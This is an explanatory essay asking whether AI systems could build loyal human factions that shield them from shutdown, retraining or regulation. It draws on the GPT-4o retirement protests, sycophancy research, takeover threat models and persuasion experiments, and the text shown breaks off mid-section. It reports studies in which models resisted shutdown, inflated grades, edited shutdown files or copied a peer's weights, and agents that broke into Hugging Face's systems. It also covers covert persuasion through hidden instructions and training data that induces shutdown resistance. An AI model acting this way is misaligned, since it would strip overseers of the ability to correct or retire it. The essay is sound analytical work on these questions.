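# Could AI systems cultivate loyal human factions that defend them against oversight?

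## What the claim says and the terms it needs

Some AI safety researchers worry that an AI system might one day protect itself by winning human supporters who would resist attempts to shut it down, retrain it, replace it or regulate it. In a small hypothetical case, a company announces that it will withdraw an old chatbot model in two weeks. Users who talk to the model every day find one another online, name their campaign, circulate a petition and a template letter to legislators, and agree to cancel their subscriptions on the same day. The company then postpones the withdrawal.

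Parts of this have happened. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, withdrew its model GPT-4o in August 2025 and restored it for paying subscribers after users pushed back, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). The claim is that the AI, or someone acting through it, could help bring such defenders together and keep them together. This goes further than people defending a product they like, which is common. Judging the claim takes some knowledge of how a chatbot acquires the manner that people grow fond of, and some care with words like "loyal".

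### How a chatbot gets its manner

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a neural network that developers train in two broad stages. In pre-training, the network learns to predict how text continues, using an enormous collection of books, web pages, code and forum threads. To predict what a character in a story will say next, it needs some model of that character's beliefs, aims and style. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) compares the pre-trained network to an author who has to understand the psychology of many characters, and calls each character the network can simulate a "persona". Post-training then refines one persona, the helpful assistant, and makes it the character that users normally meet.

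OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the second stage. The company first trains the network on ideal answers written by people or existing models. It then gives the network prompts, rates its answers, and adjusts it to make highly rated answers more likely. The rating combines several reward signals, including whether the answer is correct, whether it is safe, and whether users like it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, much of the rating comes from a reward model, which is another network trained on human comparisons to predict which of two answers people tend to prefer.

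Sycophancy is an AI model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate its user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) traces how feedback can produce it. If the people comparing answers favour those that accept the user's premise, the reward model learns to favour agreement. Training the chatbot against that reward model then makes it agree more, even when the premise is false. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) reviews work which found that, in one set of comparisons from Anthropic, the developer of the chatbot Claude, matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people chose. Feedback may not fully explain sycophancy, because Perez and colleagues reported in 2023 that models show it after pre-training alone, though the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist could not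 reproduce this on OpenAI's models.

An update to GPT-4o in April 2025 publicly demonstrated the mechanism. OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them toward impulsive acts. Users who tried it before launch had liked it, though some expert testers had said that it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway, then began withdrawing it within days. The company had not set out to build a model that fuelled anger. Its early assessment was that the changes in combination had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

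*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* also reviews a comparison of 11 models, which found that in 48% of cases they affirmed whichever side of a moral conflict the user took. Someone who complains to such a model about the company that plans to retire it may well get sympathy, and might come to side with the model against the company, even if the model planned none of this.

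A chatbot with memory saves notes about the user, or passages from earlier chats, and feeds them back in when a new chat begins. The network itself usually stays fixed between conversations. To the user, the chatbot can seem something like an acquaintance who remembers her sister's name. OpenAI saw memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it does so broadly.

Post-training does not fix the persona firmly in place. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three open models play 275 roles, from reviewer to ghost, and recorded the average internal activity for each role. In all three models, the main direction of variation ran from fantastical characters to characters much like the default assistant. They then tracked where a model sat on that line during conversations. Coding help and other bounded tasks kept it near the assistant end, while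 emotional disclosures and pressing the model about its own nature moved it away. In one test with a simulated user in distress, Llama 3.3 70B drifted until it encouraged suicidal thoughts, and holding its internal activity within a normal range reduced the problem. Pushing a model far from the assistant end often made it speak in a mystical, theatrical style.

Those models are small by the standards of late 2026, so the experiment shows that such drift can happen, but not how often it does in current products. Still, a bond seems most likely to form in long, confiding conversations and in conversations about what the AI "really is". Such drift also means that users who want "the model" back may each have a somewhat different character in mind.

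### What counts as oversight

Oversight is the power of developers, courts, regulators or legislatures to inspect, correct, restrict, retrain, retire or shut down an AI system. Most oversight is routine. OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that GPT-4o and several other models would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, explaining that newer models now had the qualities people valued and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* records that three versions of GPT-5.1 followed on 11 March. All these models stayed available through the company's API, the interface programmers use to connect their own software to a model. Retiring a model can therefore mean withdrawing it from one product while it keeps running elsewhere.

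Retraining changes a model's behaviour, sometimes without changing its name, and a user may notice only that an old companion sounds different. Access limits restrict who may use a model or for what, without changing the model itself. For instance, they may keep minors away from some features. Regulation applies to many developers at once and moves slowly, through public bodies that anyone can petition.

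Defenders of a model would need different kinds of influence in each case, because a company can reverse its own retirement decision in a day, while a statute requires votes. The stakes also differ. If a company retires a model because few people use it, a campaign against the retirement is resisting a product decision, which is not alarming. The worry is that the same people could use the same methods to delay a withdrawal that the developer or a court had ordered because the model was dangerous.

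### Faction, loyalty and attachment

A faction is a group of people who share an identity and coordinate to press for a common aim against opponents. Loyalty is continued support for a person, group or system when that support requires sacrifice and alternatives exist. Attachment is an emotional bond with a chatbot that leads a person to seek it out and to feel distress at losing it.

A customer who dislikes an update because the new version seems curt might post an irritated review and move to a competitor. None of the three words fits him, and leaving is the opposite of loyalty. In the aggregate, though, customers like him are hard to distinguish from people the words do fit. OpenAI reported that the subscribers who wanted GPT-4o back needed more time to move creative work to another model and preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth. Needing time to move work is normal when switching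 products. A preference for warmth could be taste or attachment, and complaint forms don't distinguish the two.

A woman who confides in a chatbot every night for a year and grieves when it is discontinued, but tells nobody, is attached to it. She might also be loyal if she had kept paying for it when a better and cheaper one was available. But she doesn't belong to a faction, and the developer would know of her only through its usage figures.

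Suppose an organiser spends her evenings arranging meetings between fellow users and a state legislator. If those users coordinate and think of themselves as a group, she is in a faction, and because she is giving up her evenings, she is also loyal. She can be loyal without being attached to the model, since she may run a small business on it or believe on principle that companies should not delete such systems. Her loyalty also doesn't show that the AI helped bring this about, because she could have read about the retirement in a newspaper.

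So the number of attached users is a poor measure of a faction's size. It could be far too high, because most people who grieve never organise, and it would leave out organisers who don't grieve.

### The six premises

For an AI system to cultivate a loyal faction that shields it from oversight, six things have to be true:

1. Something directs the AI's influence toward its own preservation.
2. The AI can change minds.
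3. It can draw people into a group.
4. Those people stay loyal at a cost to themselves.
5. They come to treat the overseers as opponents.
6. The group has enough influence to delay or stop oversight.

The "something" in the first premise is deliberately vague. It could be the system's own aim, a training and sales process that happens to favour models people will defend, or a person who steers the system for private ends.

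It matters whether the claim needs all six premises, because all six together can be unlikely even when each one is likely. If each premise held with a probability of 0.7 given the ones before it, all six would hold with a probability of about 0.12. (The 0.7 is illustrative, not an estimate.)

The claim probably doesn't need the fifth term, hostility toward the overseer. A faction has opponents by definition, but the overseer does not have to be one of them. People defending a model can try to win over a regulator while directing their anger at campaigners who want a ban. Subscribers who are fond of a company can still beg it to change its mind. Hostility would make a group harder to reason with, and perhaps more willing to break rules, but a friendly group can also cause delay.

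The full claim does need the other five premises, though some in a weaker form than they first suggest. Persuasion is a change in someone's attitude or behaviour caused by communication, so an AI that draws a person into a group has persuaded her at least to join, even if her opinions haven't changed. An AI that only introduced its existing admirers to one another would satisfy the third premise with very little of the persuasion that the second describes.

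The fourth premise requires more loyalty the longer a dispute lasts. OpenAI gave 15 days' notice of a decision in January 2026, and a group contesting a decision like that has to stay together for about two weeks, whereas a fight over a statute can last years. The sixth premise must hold however short the dispute is, because if the group cannot affect the decision, oversight goes ahead no matter how loyal its members are.

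Weaker claims require less. A developer might keep a flawed model running because thousands of attached users would be distraught without it. This could happen without the AI or anyone else seeking that outcome or recruiting users. Or an AI might persuade a single minister to drop a bill, which requires direction, persuasion and influence but no group. Both would be real failures of oversight, but they wouldn't show that an AI can build a faction.

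### Earlier versions of the idea

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed six "superpowers", the capacities that would matter most to an AI trying to take control of the world. One is social manipulation. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group summary of the chapter, lists its uses as escaping human control, getting support and encouraging desired courses of action. A capacity counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of global civilisation. In Bostrom's takeover story, the AI pretends to be nice while it prepares, and once it acts openly it may kill the humans to remove opposition, so any supporters are useful only for a limited time. The same summary includes an objection from the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who doubted that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power.

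Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in 2022 that even AIs of roughly human ability could defeat humanity through sheer numbers, since whoever trained the first such system could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. These AIs might recruit human allies through manipulation, threats or sincere promises of good treatment later. The allies would rent servers, or buy property in their own names so that the AIs had somewhere safe to run. Karnofsky also thought that governments might hesitate to attack an AI base with enough allies and enough destructive potential, which comes close to the sixth premise. He deliberately set aside the first premise and asked what AIs could do if, for whatever reason, they tried.

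Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue for the first premise in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. They reason that self-preservation helps with almost any other goal, so a capable agent may well acquire it as a goal, and that until robots are dexterous and common, such an agent would have to work through people. In a steep hierarchy, the agent could need to persuade only the person at the top, for example a dictator who receives technological or political advantages in return. Elsewhere, it could use social media to influence public opinion and therefore elections, and push politics toward less regulation of AI and more data centres. An AI that expected its developer to replace it might act early and accept a higher risk of discovery.

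Bengio and colleagues also point out that some people are hard to persuade, and that a failed attempt may reveal part of the AI's plan. This is a serious obstacle to a secret conspiracy but much less of one to a campaign for a popular chatbot, because the campaign's members know what they are defending and can say so in public. All three accounts treat people as targets, accomplices or voters, and barely explain why supporters would stay together as a group once the cause required sacrifices.

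A separate body of work concerns people who use AI that is loyal to them to seize power. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that a leader with obedient AI soldiers and officials could do without human supporters. In the faction scenario, people are loyal to the AI, and it depends on them for protection.

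## Intention, selection and human sponsors

Three things could direct an AI's influence toward its own preservation, as the first premise requires. A model might seek people's help to stay in use, either because training has given it that aim or because it must keep running to reach some other goal (intention). Models that people grow attached to might outlast the rest without anyone intending it (selection). Or a company, state or individual might exploit users' attachment for private ends (sponsorship). The remedies differ, since retraining a model does little to stop a sponsor, and a law against sponsors does not change a reward signal that favours flattery.

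### Intention

Saying that a model aims to survive need not imply that it has feelings. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026) defines self-preservation, without reference to consciousness, as a tendency to resist shutdown or modification even when this conflicts with the assigned task. The researchers gave each of 23 models the same software decision twice, once as the system already in use and once as the proposed replacement, which always had the better average test scores. They counted how often a model recommended keeping the old system when playing it, but switching when playing the replacement. Most models did so in more than 40% of cases. When playing the old system, they raised switching costs and operational risks that the prompt had not mentioned, but they dismissed the same costs when playing the replacement.

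A campaign against a retirement would use exactly those arguments. But a model that argues for whichever side the prompt assigns it would get the same score. The rates also vary too erratically to suggest a drive that grows with capability: 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 20.3% for GPT-5.1 Chat and 61.3% for GPT-5.2 Chat. One small model, Qwen3-8B, scored 85.6% when it answered immediately and 41.6% when it reasoned first.

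Models sometimes protect other models too. Potter and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, gave eight models office tasks, such as grading another AI agent's work, in which honest work would lead to that agent's shutdown. Without being told to prevent the shutdown, the models inflated grades, edited the file that controlled it, or copied the agent's weights (the numbers that make up a trained network) to another server. Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, reports that Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of a trusted fellow agent in 99.7% of trials.

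*Peer preservation in LLMs*, a replication with five of the models, mostly confirmed the direction of the effect, though Gemini 3 Flash's rates differed from the original ones by more than 20 percentage points. The team then replaced the AI colleague with a human employee who would lose his job over a low grade, and the four models tested bent the rules about as much for him. This is evidence against loyalty among AIs as the explanation. A general reluctance to see a colleague come to harm fits better, although the team did not establish a mechanism.

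Researchers disagree about how much of such behaviour comes from the wording of the tests. In *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies*, Google DeepMind researchers report that Gemini models misbehaved in about 2–3% of simulated scenarios. In one scenario, the model summarised a budget that recommended replacing it, and deleting a sentence about wiping the model's weights cut sabotage from 6.2% to 0.2%. The team also set tasks in Google's real safety code, where a model could weaken the software that monitors models like itself. No Gemini model did so without prompts that pushed it to. In *Understanding when and why agents scheme*, Hopman, Elstner and colleagues varied prompts, tools and stakes in four realistic settings. According to Elstner's summary, the baseline rate of scheming was near zero, and prompt wording taken from real products rarely raised it. But Dawn Song, who led the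 peer-preservation research, told Kahn that her team's prompts did not stress the importance of completing the task. Google DeepMind had blamed that kind of wording for earlier alarming results.

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, graded 19 studies and rated the evidence for both self-preservation and persuasion "weakly plausible". The grade describes the strength of the evidence, not a probability, and covers only systems available up to mid-2025. Agents have since done harm outside simulations. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, report that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents in a 2026 capability evaluation at OpenAI took part in breaking into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents had built themselves a message board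 and took unauthorised actions to help one another. This makes it harder to dismiss the laboratory results as role-play, but it is not direct evidence about human factions, because the agents were organising with one another.

A model can resist shutdown in a test without recruiting anyone, for example by editing a configuration file. To recruit, it would have to get someone to act outside the conversation and connect that person with others doing the same. Claude Haiku 4.5 came closest in these experiments. It openly refused to carry out a colleague's shutdown, argued that the colleague deserved an appeal, and in some cases tried to talk the human user out of going ahead. But it was arguing with the person who had given the order, who could still overrule it.

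The tests could understate the risk in one respect. They give the model access to files and servers, so it can interfere directly, whereas a companion chatbot with no tools can only talk. In a more informative experiment, researchers would tell such a chatbot, during a long and affectionate conversation, that its developer plans to retire it, then count how often it suggests, unasked, that the user do something about the retirement.

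If a model did have such a habit, its copies would not need to coordinate. Every conversation runs on the same network, so a slight bias in one would appear in all of them. Fortune (2026) estimated that GPT-4o still had about 100,000 daily users in February 2026. If the model had persuaded a hypothetical one in a thousand of them to write to OpenAI, the habit alone would have produced 100 letters, without any plan.

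There is little sign that GPT-4o planned its own rescue. *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* describes an experiment in which the model protected itself in only 1% of shutdown decisions when no other AI was involved, and in 43% when the scenario included a peer. The 1% rate makes such a plan unlikely, though the test was artificial and can't rule out different behaviour with a devoted user.

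### Selection

Selection can work without any such habit. Users' approval can influence a chatbot's training and its developer's decisions about whether to launch or retire it. Approval influenced both the training and the launch of the April 2025 update to GPT-4o.

OpenAI said the thumbs-up and thumbs-down reward behind that update had looked beneficial on its own. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but such ratings can also favour agreeable answers. Before the launch, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and looked at their ratings, their choices between pairs of answers and how they used it. The results were good, but the trial measured much the same approval that the training had rewarded, so it was poorly suited to catching an error in the reward. OpenAI's launch process had no specific test for sycophancy, even though its published rules for model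 behaviour discourage it. In an earlier, shorter statement, quoted by Willison (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

Outsiders can't check how much each change contributed. *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem*, a critical commentary on the episode, notes that OpenAI did not promise to stop using such ratings as a reward. It also quotes Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher who considered it risky to include thumbs-up data at all.

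Training on approval may also have its strongest effects on the people most likely to become defenders. *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Williams and colleagues that a model trained on user feedback learned to target the susceptible minority of users when it could see their traits. The average user might notice nothing. This matters for a faction because a campaign can work with a small number of very devoted people.

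Experiments on whether users want more flattery have had mixed results. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports a clear preference for AI that validates people unconditionally. But in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), participants if anything liked a chatbot less when it was made more sycophantic than its normal version. Both results can be true if companies have already tuned their models to about the level of sycophancy that users like, which is the second study's interpretation of its result. Selection would then keep sycophancy at a profitable level rather than continually increasing it.

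*The GPT-4o Shock Emotional Attachment to AI Models* (2025), a study of users' reactions to GPT-4o's sudden replacement, argues that attachment makes a model harder to discontinue, so a provider may keep an old one running longer than makes technical sense, even with known safety weaknesses.

A sycophantic model would also help its users campaign for it, because it helps with whatever they want. If a user proposes a petition, the model will praise the idea and draft the petition. Any competent chatbot can draft a petition, so that help adds little, and the encouragement probably matters more. A franker model might mention that the newer version is safer, or that the user has slept badly since taking up the cause, and the user might then drop the campaign.

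### How strong could selection be?

A hypothetical calculation shows how quickly selection could work. Suppose developers try three times to retire each of 100,000 models, 1% of which have devoted defenders at the start. A model survives each attempt with probability 0.4 if it has such defenders and 0.1 if it doesn't.

| Retirement attempts | Ordinary models left | Defended models left | Defended share |
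|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99,000 | 1,000 | 1% |
| 1 | 9,900 | 400 | 3.9% |
| 2 | 990 | 160 | 13.9% |
| 3 | 99 | 64 | 39.3% |

After three attempts, 0.1% of the ordinary models remain (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) and 6.4% of the defended ones (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4). Defended models have gone from 1% of all models to about 39% of the survivors, even though no model in the example tries to survive and developers retired more than 90% of the defended ones.

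The arithmetic assumes that the attempts are independent, so surviving one doesn't change a model's chance of surviving the next. Suppose instead that half of the defended models have fanatical supporters and survive each attempt with probability 0.7, while the other half have supporters who give up easily and survive with probability 0.1. The average at the first attempt is still 0.4. But after three attempts, nearly all the surviving defended models are ones with fanatical supporters, and the defended share of all survivors is 63%.

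The calculation also assumes that developers don't get better at handling protests. If they do, and a defended model's chance of remaining falls from 0.4 to 0.2 and then to 0.1, only 8 of the 1,000 remain and their share is about 7%. The one well-known case looks more like this. OpenAI restored GPT-4o after the protests of August 2025, but retired it in February 2026 despite what Gizmodo's *OpenAI Users Launch Movement to Save Most Sycophantic Version of ChatGPT* called a growing uproar.

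Selection by survival alone is also weak because there are so few models. Companies offer dozens of widely used chatbots, not 100,000. If one model among 100 is defended, the most likely outcome after three attempts is that none of the 100 survives, and luck matters far more than any advantage. Selection becomes stronger if developers copy the traits of popular models into new ones, or if it acts on things more numerous than models. *Selection Pressures on LM Personas* argued that such pressures were already acting on personas, which users can copy and share as text. The spiral personas described in *The rise of parasitic AI* are a possible example.

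Developers do copy traits, at least in part. Fortune reported that OpenAI considered how much users liked GPT-4o's warmth when it developed GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and it let users choose a style and tone. It also added guardrails that discouraged the kind of relationship GPT-4o's users had formed, and those users complained that they didn't connect with GPT-5.2 in the same way. OpenAI therefore reproduced GPT-4o's warmth more readily than its users' attachment. It is unclear whether warmth alone will lead users to defend later models.

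Selection can also favour good behaviour. Lo and Zhao built a mathematical model in which each AI lineage, a family of systems with shared weights and infrastructure, splits its effort between serving humans and copying itself. Serving humans normally slows a lineage's growth. Occasionally, however, a shared failure hits the whole lineage, and humans decide which systems to restore. If they mostly restore those that have helped them, helpfulness insures a lineage against such failures and can spread without any system planning it. This works only if people can tell which systems helped. Below a minimum accuracy, selection favours no helpfulness at all, because systems that served only themselves are restored too. A campaign to bring back a retired chatbot resembles this kind of restoration, and sycophancy makes people worse at judging whether the chatbot did them good.

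### Sponsorship

A human sponsor could produce the same outcome on purpose. A company that expects a strict law on companion chatbots could have its chatbot tell users who seem fond of it about the bill and offer to find their legislator's address. A government could do the same with a popular chatbot it controls, to protect its access to what users confide. Companies such as TikTok have mobilised their users by simpler means, but a chatbot would tailor the message to each user and be a source she trusts. A sponsor would also have a reason to deepen users' relationships with the chatbot. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) warn in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* that deepening relationships with AI systems may compromise people's ability to control those systems.

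The case for this route rests mostly on motive and means, and the means seem easy to obtain. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes training data in which an assistant argues for its own continuation, produced using 454 training prompts on subjects such as hypothetical shutdowns, company budgets and public reactions to AI retirements. The researchers' instructions allowed the assistant to recast appeals to relationships or unfinished work as points about switching costs and disruption to users. They also required it to admit its conflict of interest, avoid manipulation and accept that humans have the final say. A sponsor could omit those requirements, and might not need training at all, since a few lines in the hidden instructions that precede each conversation could be enough.

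A sponsor does not necessarily want the model to survive. A company may want its users to fight a regulator and still retire their favourite model a few months later because it costs too much to run. Those users would be protecting the company's freedom from oversight. The Keep4o campaign is a poor example of sponsorship because its members were fighting the company that would have been the obvious sponsor.

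### Telling the routes apart

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that she has read about its coming retirement. It replies that it would be sorry to lose their talks and offers to help her write to the company. A model with an aim of its own could produce that reply, but so could a sycophantic model responding to her sadness or a model following a sponsor's instructions. The letter and the petition that grew out of it would be the same in each case. Users who notice sycophancy already disagree about its cause. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found that some blame the training process, many suspect a deliberate business decision, and others hold users themselves responsible.

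Testers can separate the explanations by changing what the user wants. If someone uses a new account to ask the same model for help writing in favour of its retirement, a sycophantic model should help just as readily, while a model that aims to stay in use should raise objections or do the job badly. To look for a sponsor, a tester could ask about a law that would cost the company money but leave the model running, and see whether the model objects to that too. Testers can also change what is under threat, as the replication with human employees did. A model that argues just as strongly for a rival chatbot is probably not protecting itself. Another useful test is to delete phrases from the prompt one at a time, as the Google DeepMind team did.

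These tests work best on a model that behaves the same whether or not it recognises them, and models increasingly recognise tests. Auditors can also look for the habit directly. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) uses sentences about an assistant that opposes its own replacement by citing transition risks and sunk costs, each stopping just before the cause so that the model has to supply it. The answer can suggest what to investigate, but a model can be wrong about why it does things.

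The routes can also combine. If the people rating a model's answers like to hear that it wants to stay, training on their approval might give it a real tendency to avoid shutdown. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) cites a 2023 finding by Perez and colleagues that models expressed a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown after more training on human feedback. The paper also cautions that choosing to keep running in a test does not demonstrate a motive or intention.

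Evidence of sponsorship would mostly come from people's contracts, internal messages, hidden instructions and choice of training data. The data alone may reveal little. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) generated 6,575 datasets that read like ordinary training material but induce one of eight unexpected behaviours, including resistance to shutdown. In 63% of trials, machine-learning researchers who read a sample of these datasets correctly picked a behaviour that the data would induce, compared with 50% expected from guessing. A leading language model was correct in 86%. A developer could therefore teach a model to resist retirement by accident, and a sponsor could do it deliberately with the same files, so distinguishing the two would require evidence about why someone chose those files.

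## How far AI can change minds

The second premise is that an AI can change minds. If people ignore an AI, it can't threaten oversight by using its influence to protect itself. Researchers have tested this premise more thoroughly than the others because they can randomly assign people to chatbots and compare their answers afterwards. The results of two large experiments from 2026 seem to conflict. In one, AI systems changed more minds than a group of elite debaters that included four world champions. In the other, a chatbot covertly tried to persuade its users for eight weeks and hardly changed their views.

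### AI against expert persuaders

For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. In the first three, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a partner who argued for it, and rated it again. The partner was an AI or a human, and the researchers did not reveal which. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. A persuader's effect is the average final rating of the people it talked to minus the control group's average final rating.

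The human persuaders included random online workers, debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and canvassers from a British fundraising firm. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours researching them, and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The canvassers had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

| Human persuaders | Number | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
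|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

(The lead over the coached debaters comes from one experiment and the other leads from a pooled analysis, so the last two columns do not add up to the same total in every row.)

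Coaching let the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They improved by about one point, which could be due to chance. Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

Most of this advantage seems to come from speed. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0, with a margin of error of less than two points. The slower AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across the human and AI groups, the number of claims predicted nearly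 all the variation in persuasiveness. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants mostly could not tell them apart.

The AI won by doing what a well-briefed debater does, but faster, and nothing in the results suggests that it had found a hidden weakness in human psychology. A chatbot keeps this advantage in ordinary use because nobody limits its speed. The advantage may shrink when the subject is the chatbot's own future, because there are far fewer facts to cite about why one model should stay in service than about tax or immigration.

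The volume of information is probably not the whole explanation either. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, instructed several models to persuade with information. The instruction made the Claude, Gemini and Grok models slightly more persuasive, but GPT-4.1 raised support for its side by only 12.7 percentage points with it, compared with 17.1 without it.

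### Eight weeks of covert argument

In these experiments, people agreed to discuss a political topic for money. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) instead studied people using a chatbot for their own purposes. They built one with the usual features, such as web search and voice, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. After giving participants four weeks to get used to it, they randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups.

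For the next eight weeks, one group used a chatbot with a hidden instruction to argue against the user's existing view of universal basic income, a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. It was to do so in a sentence or two, and only when the conversation offered a natural opening. The other two groups used the chatbot without this instruction. At the end, each person in one of those groups also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

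Eight weeks of covert argument by the chatbot moved the average answer by about a twentieth of a point (0.034 standard deviations) on a five-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement. The single open conversation moved it by about half a point (0.36 standard deviations). When the answers were treated as a yes-or-no vote on paying every adult $1,500 a month, the shifts were 1 and 21 percentage points. The covert effect was only just distinguishable from zero on the full scale, and was not distinguishable from zero in the yes-or-no version.

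The covert figure is an intention-to-treat estimate. It compares everyone the researchers assigned to the covert chatbot with everyone they did not, whether or not basic income came up in their conversations. It came up at least once for only 60% of the covert group. The estimate therefore suits a company deciding whether such an instruction is worth giving, since the company cannot choose what users talk about. It is a poor guide to how persuasive the chatbot's remarks were to the people who read them.

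Reaching even 60% of the group took some effort. After five weeks only about a third had encountered the topic, so the researchers added an economic news story and suggested questions about money to everyone's home page. They also paid participants for each week in which they had at least ten conversations. A company trying the same thing on ordinary users might reach fewer.

Members of the covert group were also somewhat more likely than the control group to say that the chatbot was biased and trying to persuade them, and somewhat less willing to keep using it or recommend it to a friend. But they trusted it about as much and used it about as often during the experiment. Even this mild discontent would matter to a company that has to keep its customers.

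### Exposure and effect

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, offer a way to reconcile the two experiments. Following the political scientist John Zaller, they divide persuasion into two steps. A person has to receive a message before she can accept it. In its simplest form:

average effect = share of people who receive the message × average effect on those who receive it

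Every participant in the contest with the debaters received the message, so the results measure only how much the message persuaded people who received it. The field experiment measured that effect multiplied by the share of people who received the message.

The open conversation in the field experiment was about ten times as effective as the covert chatbot, and the formula shows where that difference came from. Being in the covert group raised the share of people who heard the chatbot argue its assigned side by 51 percentage points. Dividing 0.034 by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 standard deviations on each person reached, provided that the instruction had no effect on people who never heard the argument. Limited exposure thus roughly halved the effect, and the weakness of each exposure reduced it about fivefold again. (These are rough figures, because the estimate for people reached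 could be anywhere from zero to 0.14.)

Each exposure was probably so weak partly because the covert conversations contained little about basic income, a median of 54 words against 212 from the chatbot that argued openly. Some of the effect had probably also worn off before the final survey, whereas the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately. Among people who had had a natural opening within the last day, the estimate for those reached was about 0.14, though these people may have differed from the rest in other ways.

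Hearing the argument more often did not seem to make people more likely to accept it. Those whose earlier chats suggested the most openings for it heard it more than twice as often as those with the fewest, but were no more persuaded.

The two studies are therefore consistent. A long, open argument with an AI changes many people's answers, but these arguments seldom happen unless someone arranges them. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that elections or voting came up in about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026, a few weeks before the midterms.

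Getting people to talk to a persuasive chatbot is expensive for an outsider. Chen and colleagues advertised on Meta's platforms, offering people a dollar to talk to a political chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement, 73 sent the chatbot at least two messages. The researchers estimated that persuading one voter by chatbot would cost $48–74, compared with about $100 for video advertising.

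That comparison favors chatbots because it assumes that a chatbot's effect in an experiment carries over fully to the real world, but that only 1% of a video's does. The 1% figure was the lowest estimate from the 12 experts surveyed. With the median estimate of 14%, the video would cost only about $7 per voter.

AI models are becoming more persuasive in conversation. In the 2025 experiments, chatbots were about as persuasive as human campaign videos, but newer models have since overtaken the videos. In the 2026 comparison by Chen and colleagues, a conversation with one of four models raised support for letting undocumented immigrants pay in-state college tuition by an average of 20.3 points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. But better arguments don't reach people who don't want to have the conversation.

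A company whose chatbot people already use every day doesn't have to pay to reach an audience. It only has to steer conversations to the subject. If the subject is the chatbot's own retirement, users who care about it may raise it themselves.

### From opinions to actions

A faction needs people who act, and changing someone's opinion does not necessarily lead them to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues measured both opinions and actions in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026). Across two studies, 14,779 British adults talked to an AI. For some of them, the AI argued for one of eight real petitions, on causes such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Participants counted as having signed only if they went to a separate website, entered a name and email address, and agreed to receive messages from the organisation behind the petition.

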